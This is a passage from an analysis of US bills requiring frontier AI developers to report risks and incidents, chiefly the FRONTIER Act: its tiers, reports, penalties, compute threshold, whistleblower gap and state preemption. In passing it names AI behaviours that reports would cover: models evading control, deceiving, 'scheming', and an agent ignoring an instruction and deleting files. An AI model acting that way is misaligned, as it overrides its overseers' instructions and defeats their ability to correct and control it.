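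The most obvious drawback is that the reporting duty could expire. If Congress put the duty in Section 705, the sunset clause would apply to it, and developers might stop reporting during a lapse like the one in 2025. Congress could avoid this by putting the duty in its own section and exempting it from the sunset clause, as it has done for reviews of foreign takeovers. People who already think the DPA is too broad would probably object to another permanent power.

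Jurisdiction is also a problem because the House Financial Services Committee and the Senate Banking Committee oversee the DPA, and neither specializes in AI. They could consult other committees, but this would take time and give more members a chance to object. If the clause went into the annual defense bill instead, the armed services committees would also be involved.

The Act's defense purpose suits reports on cyberattacks, biological weapons and the theft of model weights, and it gives the government a reason to keep those reports secret. It is less suited to reports on the risk that a developer loses control of its own model. Congress could settle the legal question by expressly declaring that risk a matter of national defense, but officials might still neglect reports that didn't help them with defense planning. The renewal is therefore a better fit for a narrow duty to report security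 risks than for general oversight of frontier AI.

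## Granting the power in a separate bill

A separate bill can cover risks that have little to do with defense production, and it doesn't have to expire when the DPA does. The most developed proposal is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026 with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

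The FRONTIER Act came from a much larger discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the draft was 269 pages long and came out only seven weeks before the bill. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, shows that the draft also covered schools, layoffs and fraud. The bill keeps the oversight of frontier models and drops most of the rest, including funding for the responsible agency and protection for whistleblowers.

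### Who would have to report

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by its sponsors, relies on Congress's power over interstate and foreign commerce, so the reports it requires need no link to the DPA. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training one.

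The duties increase with the developer's size, which the bill measures over the previous 36 months and together with affiliated companies:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents.
- A "large" frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also register, publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly summarize the risks of using its models internally.
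- A "very large" frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. The LessWrong post estimates that about five companies qualify.

Large developers would also need yearly audits, and very large ones would need continuing assessments by licensed verifiers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The FRONTIER Act's lowest tier has no revenue minimum. According to the LessWrong post, a well-funded lab with no revenue could have trained frontier models under the June draft without any obligations. The FRONTIER Act closes only part of this gap, because its higher tiers apply only to labs that meet both a revenue and a spending minimum. A lab that had spent $10 billion and sold nothing would still not have to register or publish a framework.

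### The reports and the penalties

A large developer must register with the Commerce Department by filing a statement of its names, offices, contact people and main owners, and paying a fee. It must renew the statement every year. The duty starts a year after the bill becomes law, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

A developer must publish a deployment report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must state the model's intended uses and restrictions, and describe any catastrophic risk assessments done under the developer's framework and their results. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons, committing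 certain crimes or cyberattacks without supervision, or evading control. The developer may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must then send an unredacted copy to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

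Companies can use a model for months without releasing it, so the bill also requires large developers to send the Under Secretary a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use. They must do this every three months unless the Under Secretary agrees to another schedule.

The bill protects the confidentiality of companies' reports less clearly than Section 705 does. The Under Secretary must restrict access to the incident reports and internal-use summaries to staff who need them. But the bill's express exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records, covers only material from the licensed verifiers' assessments. For the other reports, Commerce would have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information. State attorneys general who opt in would also receive copies, and the bill does not override state public-records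 laws.

The penalties would be much higher than under the DPA. A developer that breaks the reporting rules would face a civil fine of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. The US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general would have to sue to collect it, but would not have to prove that the violation was willful. The fine for failing to register would be $10,000 a day.

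### An example with two models

Suppose a developer has had $60 million in revenue and spent $2 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It trains one model with 3 × 10^26 operations, then trains another from scratch with 5 × 10^25.

The larger model used three times the threshold, so the company is a frontier developer. Its revenue and spending also make it a large one, though far from very large. The smaller model used half the threshold and isn't a frontier model. The duties are therefore:

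- **For the 3 × 10^26 model:** publish a report at deployment, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, cover the model in the company's framework, and include any internal use in the three-month summaries.
- **For the 5 × 10^25 model:** none of these, even if it is the more capable of the two.
- **For the company:** register and renew every year, because it trained the larger model.

The company could owe up to $30 million, half its revenue for three years, if it reported the theft of the larger model's weights 30 days late. It would not have to report a theft of only the smaller model's weights.

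Whether the smaller model is a frontier model also depends on how the company made it. If the company had fine-tuned the larger model instead of starting from scratch, the bill would count both rounds of training, and the total of 3.5 × 10^26 would make the result a frontier model. But if it had trained the smaller model on text generated by the larger one, a common technique called distillation, the definition would not clearly count the larger model's compute.

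### What the bill restores from the 2023 order

The FRONTIER Act uses the same general compute threshold as the 2023 order, but asks for different information:

| Subject | 2023 order and BIS's proposed rule | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Over 10^26 operations, with no lower threshold for biological data |
| Training plans | Required; BIS wanted plans for the next six months | Not required |
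| Computing clusters | Existence, location and total power | Not required |
| Model weights | Who owned and held them, and how the company protected them | Large developers publish how they protect them; all frontier developers report theft |
| Test results | Sent to Commerce, whether or not the company released the model | Published at deployment; Commerce gets an unredacted copy if the developer redacts anything |
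| Incidents | No separate duty | Within 72 hours |
| Internal use | No separate duty | Large developers summarize the risks every three months |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 and a year in prison, after a criminal conviction | $1 million per violation per day, as a civil fine |

The bill does not restore advance notice of training. A company qualifies only once it has begun training a frontier model, and it doesn't have to say in its registration statement what it plans to train next. The government might first learn about a model from the deployment report, or from an internal-use summary if the developer is large.

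The bill also doesn't restore cluster reports, which would have given the government an independent way to estimate who could train a model above the threshold. Without them, Commerce would depend on developers to come forward, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no subpoena power to check whether they have. BIS could still send surveys under Section 705, which the bill does not repeal.

The bill partly restores the delivery of red-team results. If a company redacts a dangerous finding about biological weapons from its deployment report, the Under Secretary still sees the full version. However, the Under Secretary receives the report only at deployment, and it must contain "information relating to" the results, so a summary might be enough. The smallest developers may have no results to give, because the bill requires results from assessments made under a company's framework, and only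 large developers must have one.

### A narrower bill and earlier attempts

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed a bill that deals only with reporting. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would decide which models and developers to cover, using "capability or other thresholds". Those developers would have seven days to report dangerous activity to Commerce. If the danger was imminent or ongoing, Commerce would have to require a faster report and tell congressional leaders within 48 hours of receiving it. Moran described the bill as an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS.

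Moran's seven-day deadline is longer than the 72-hour one, but so is the list of what developers must report. It includes near misses that avoided harm only by luck, models that can greatly speed up AI research without being prompted to, and capabilities that could materially help someone develop biological weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks. A developer that discovered such a capability in a red-team test would have to tell Commerce within a week, even if it never released the model. For the most serious results, this requirement is closer to the 2023 order than the FRONTIER Act is.

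Moran's bill would also protect the reports better. It would exempt them from federal and state disclosure laws. Agencies could use them to respond to a danger, but not to regulate or punish the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty. These protections could encourage candid reporting, but they could also stop Commerce from tightening the rules for a developer whose reports revealed a pattern of carelessness. Commerce could subpoena records and impose fines of up to $2 million a day. The bill does not require registration, deployment reports or regular summaries, so a developer with no reportable activity would send nothing.

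Earlier Senate proposals went beyond reporting. In 2024 Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Angus King and Jerry Moran proposed federal oversight of frontier AI hardware, development and deployment (Office of Sen. Jack Reed, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). The FRONTIER Act does not cover hardware. The four senators and Maggie Hassan then introduced S. 5616, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on December 19 (U.S. Senate, 2024), but it lapsed about two weeks later when that Congress ended.

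A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal relied on government testing. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Department would have had 90 days to start standardized tests, some of them classified, of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The tests would have looked for risks such as loss of control and "scheming behavior". Government testing would produce results even if a developer ran few tests of its own.

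### The compute threshold

The most serious problem with the FRONTIER Act is probably that the Under Secretary may raise its compute threshold but may not lower it. The Under Secretary must consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" when setting the threshold, but more efficient training is a reason to lower it.

Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) states that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act would not have required Anthropic to file deployment reports for those models or to report any theft of their weights.

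The sponsors want to spare smaller companies. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, said that it covers only a "handful of companies", and officials can't gradually extend the rules to startups because they can only raise the compute threshold. But the revenue and spending tests could protect startups instead. Congress could keep the 10^26 threshold for small developers and make large ones report on their most capable models regardless of compute. It could also copy Moran's capability thresholds.

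### Unclear incidents and a thin office

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes "loss of control" of a model but doesn't explain the phrase. It's unclear, for example, whether a developer has lost control if an AI agent ignores an instruction and deletes some files. The definition sets no minimum level of harm for this category, so a cautious company might report trivial failures while another reports almost nothing. The deception category is narrower because it excludes tests designed to elicit deception and requires a materially increased catastrophic risk.

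One reply is that early reporting rules need some flexibility, because nobody can list every way a model might fail. The Under Secretary can also require more information in incident reports. But the bill gives the Under Secretary no express power to define "loss of control", and after *Loper Bright* a court might not defer to the official's reading. Congress could add examples and a minimum level of seriousness. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored the bill, wanted to add language on containing models.

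The Under Secretary would receive the reports, but the bill creates the position only in a definition and gives it no budget, staff or special hiring powers. The June draft would have put CAISI in charge, with $100 million a year. LawAI describes this as an expanded, "quasi-regulatory" role. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI, and its fees cover only the cost of registration. Congress could fund the office in a later spending bill, but the Under Secretary would have to write three sets of rules and set up two reporting systems within 180 days of the FRONTIER Act becoming law.

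State enforcement is a partial safeguard against federal neglect. However, state attorneys general must opt in under regulations that the bill says the Under Secretary "may" write, so an administration that disliked the law could stall by delaying them. Changing "may" to "shall" and setting a deadline would help prevent this.

### Whistleblowers

The June draft prohibited AI companies from retaliating against workers who reported violations of federal AI law, and entitled those workers to reinstatement and double back pay. The FRONTIER Act has no such protection. An employee could report confidentially through its incident reporting system, which is open to the public, but the Under Secretary doesn't have to review public reports, and the bill offers no remedy if the company finds out and fires the employee. Outsiders would struggle to notice a false internal-use summary, so this omission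 weakens the reporting duty. The sponsors could restore the draft's language without changing anything else in the bill.

### Preemption of state laws

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, may be the FRONTIER Act's most contentious feature. California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as targets. States could still protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI, and enforce laws that don't single out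 AI developers.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate to set a federal minimum and let states add to it. They warned against trading strong state laws for weaker federal standards. The bill's sponsors reply that developers need one national standard. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and cosponsor, called the alternative a "fifty-state patchwork".

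The public would lose less than the objection suggests where the federal and state duties are similar. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft's rules on frameworks "closely track the state laws". The FRONTIER Act keeps much of that material and shortens the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours. Its preemption is also narrower than the draft's, which would have displaced any state law specifically targeting AI model development. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, welcomed the narrower preemption in a statement published by Capitol Releases. But the Act's preemption has no end date, while the draft's would have expired after three years.

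Under this wording, a state could also argue that its existing duties are not "new", whatever the sponsors intended. The clause on incident reporting covers any "AI model", but the federal duty applies only above 10^26 operations, so states might be unable to require reports about smaller models. Congress could fix this by preempting state duties only for models that the federal duties cover.

### Where the bills stand

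The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day the sponsors introduced it. These committees are better suited to AI than the ones that oversee the DPA, but no expiring law forces them to act. Subramanyam had hoped for a committee vote in September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action beyond the referral as of September 9. A week later, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor. It is unclear whether either committee has voted on the FRONTIER Act since.

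The FRONTIER Act also has to compete with other AI bills. Dozens were before Congress in September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). That month, senators from both parties were preparing their own AI safety bill (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). On November 19, House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline for a future bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Because the 119th Congress is about to end, the FRONTIER Act will probably also need to be reintroduced in January, which would give its sponsors a chance to fix the threshold and restore the whistleblower protections.
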